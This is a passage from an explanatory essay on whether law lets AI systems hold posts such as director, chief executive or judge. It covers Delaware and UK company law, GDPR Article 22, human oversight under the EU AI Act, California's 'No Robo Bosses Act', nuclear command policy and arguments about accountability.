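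A chief executive is usually an officer appointed by the board, and Delaware's section on officers doesn't require officers to be human. It lets the company's bylaws or board set their titles and duties. OpenAI's main company is registered in Delaware, so the state's rule on directors would keep an AI out of Altman's board seat but might not keep it out of his post as chief executive. A court might still decide that only a legal person can be an officer, since officers sign documents and owe duties to the company.

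Under Delaware's rule that directors must be human, a director may still ask an AI how to vote on every question and then vote that way. She would be taking a risk, because Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff or an outside "person" with expert competence, and it is unclear how far a court would extend this protection to reliance on an AI's advice.

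Britain is less strict. According to an official note on the *Companies Act 2006*, every company needs at least one director who is "a natural person, ie an individual", but its other directors can be companies. An AI system can't be a director because it is not a legal person, but a company that follows its instructions could be one. That company would also need a human director, so the arrangement would involve two people acting as fronts for the AI. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would require all directors to be human, but governments have been slow to bring it into force.

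Constitutions set eligibility conditions for some offices but not all. In Albania only someone eligible for election to parliament can become a minister, which may be why the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for Diella. The US Constitution requires a president to be a "natural born Citizen" aged at least 35, but sets no such conditions for federal judges, who "hold their Offices during good Behaviour". Its drafters no doubt took for granted that judges would be people. A court would almost certainly reject an AI judge, but it would have to rely on that assumption because the text does not explicitly ban one.

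### The right to a human decision

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, limits what a human front can do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or firing them can count. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

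An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign whatever the software produces. But the article covers only decisions about individuals. An AI chief executive could decide to enter the Brazilian market without human review, though it could not fire the finance director on its own.

Governments can also use the exception for decisions authorised by law. Since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions where a law permits them and an official would have no discretion. That would cover a simple tax assessment but not a prison sentence.

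### Telling review from a rubber stamp

European data-protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked beyond formal arrangements. Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud and maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found their involvement little more than symbolic, although a lower court had accepted Uber's account. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German woman refused a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. It ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority and did not treat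 the lender's formal right to decide as conclusive.

Regulators will find it harder to judge whether human review is genuine across thousands of cases. Someone who reviews 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which suggests rubber-stamping if the files are long. A low override rate is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, because the software may usually be right.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has had training. An experiment could mix files with known errors into the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches, which is much closer to what the public wants to know.

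### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used to hire, dismiss or evaluate workers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stop the system, and they should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

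Under Article 14, people must therefore be able to intervene, but they don't have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border checks. If Mona, the AI that manages the Stockholm café, counts as high-risk, it could keep giving baristas orders without formally holding the post, as long as a competent person was watching and could stop it.

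These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Act's recital on judicial decisions, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows AI to support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the Act and guide how courts read its binding articles. Those articles class many AI systems used in courts as high-risk but do not prohibit them. In examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, software that drafts small-claims decisions is high-risk, while software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload is not.

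A judge could therefore routinely sign AI drafts under the Act, as long as she was able to reject them. The Commission is more lenient about a system that checks a judge's finished draft for facts she has overlooked. This makes sense because, in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model's prediction before answering ended up with answers much closer to it. A judge who has already written her decision is less likely to let the system decide for her without meaning to.

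### California's ban on firing by software

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely on" an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the system's output for it.

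The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "primarily relies", so employers and regulators will probably have to argue about its meaning in court.

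Luna's shop is in San Francisco, so what happened there suggests how much the Act will change. A human manager could have corroborated the dismissed employee's lateness from the clock records in a few minutes, so Andon Labs would have had to send a letter but could still have dismissed the employee. The ban wouldn't stop an AI manager from hiring people, setting their pay or writing the rota.

The reviewer may use the same data as the system, so some mistakes could survive the review. If a faulty clock recorded a punctual worker as late, its records would seem to support her dismissal. An earlier draft of the Act, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which would have been more likely to uncover the fault. Legislators also removed protection for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo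 boss’* (2026). Many ride-hailing drivers, who already take most of their instructions from software, will therefore get no protection from the Act.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, even if a machine could make it well. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

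An AI system could do much of a general's other work under this policy. The word "informing" is important, though, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning of an attack might have little choice but to believe it, and would then be deciding in name only whether to retaliate.

One argument for the policy is that a person may catch a machine's error, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. More reliable machines would weaken this argument, but not the objection that no machine should order a mass killing. The policy is less secure than a statute, because a later president can replace it.

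### Do the rules only record what people think?

A law could keep an AI out of a post even when everyone it would deal with is willing to accept it. But if laws only reflect public attitudes, they aren't a separate limit on AI office-holders, because legislators would change them once people came to accept AI directors and judges.

Legislators who required company directors to be natural persons were deciding whether one company could sit on another's board, and most had no view about AI. Deep Knowledge Ventures could not legally make its program a director, but the partners let it veto investments anyway, so the law did little to limit its power. In a Hastings Law Journal note, Daeenabi argues that companies should have the option of appointing AI directors alongside human ones.

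California's Act fits the other view better. Newsom vetoed a broader version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). AI systems improved a great deal over the following year, but California still tightened its rules. The same day he signed the Act, Newsom also signed a law that stops clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement (PYMNTS, *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*).

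The Act's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, justified it to ITPro by saying that AI systems are prone to errors and bias, and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". Better systems might fix the errors and bias, but no improvement would answer his second concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) acknowledges that such systems work at a scale far beyond human capabilities, but considers it hazardous to rely on them without proper oversight.

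The Act also lets unions waive its requirements in a collective agreement, provided the agreement includes its own protections.

Law can also become more permissive than public opinion. In June 2025 Britain passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which relaxed its version of Article 22. Companies can now automate many more of their significant decisions if they tell people about them and offer human intervention on request. The strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Yet the British were among the Europeans most opposed to AI in IE University's surveys. Most voters probably never heard of the change, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept.

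The European Commission proposed something similar for the EU. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states later dropped the change from a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) does not list it among the amendments. The text could still change, as member states must negotiate it with the European Parliament, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The delay to the AI Act had more to do with late technical standards than with greater trust in AI.

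Law therefore seems to be a separate limit, but its strength depends on how hard the particular law is to change. Delaware's legislature amends its company law almost every year and could allow AI directors soon after businesses asked for them. Changing who can be US president would take two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so an AI could be popular for decades and still be ineligible.

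### Someone to sue, dismiss or punish

Another argument for these rules is that an office-holder must be someone who can be held accountable. Shareholders can sue a director who neglects her duties, or vote her off the board. A British court can ban her from running companies for up to 15 years, and an American executive who fixes prices can go to prison. Shareholders could switch off an AI director, but that threat may not make it more careful.

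One reply is that the company using the AI could be liable for any harm it causes, and insured against that liability. Suppose an AI-run company has assets of £1 million and a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. If that harm occurred, the company's assets would leave its victims £9 million short. Taking a human director's £500,000 house would reduce the shortfall only to £8.5 million. If the law required full insurance, the victims would be fully compensated. The premium would be at least £100,000 a year, or £50,000 for an AI half as likely to cause the harm, so the company would have a reason to choose the safer system.

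Under that arrangement, whether a company could afford to appoint an AI would depend largely on how good the AI's decisions were. But insurers need a track record to set a price, and AI executives have almost none. Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times, but a thousand companies using the same model might all make the same mistake in the same week.

A specialist company could also take responsibility. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose letting service companies act as a company's board, as described on Oxford Law Blogs (2017). They were thinking of companies staffed by people, but an AI developer could offer AI directors on the same terms, and could lose assets and reputation if those directors did badly.

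Compensation doesn't replace punishment. A court can fine a company for running a cartel but can't imprison it, and the fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing about the cartel. The law could instead punish the people who installed the AI or ignored warnings about it, without requiring any of them to hold the post. That might be fairer than keeping a human in office to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone held responsible for a system they barely control. If a director can't realistically check the AI's decisions, the threat of punishment will mostly make her ask for more pay to cover the risk.

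The liability argument is weakest for judges. In the United States and Britain, people generally can't sue a judge over a ruling, even a badly mistaken one. They can appeal, and a higher court could reverse an AI's ruling in the same way. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey still ruled out AI sentencing. Since people generally can't sue human judges either, wanting somebody to sue is unlikely to be their main reason.

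A better objection to AI judges is that they would be too easy to remove. Federal judges in the United States have secure posts so that a government can't dismiss them for unwelcome rulings. An AI judge would lack that protection if a justice ministry could retrain or replace it after losing a case.
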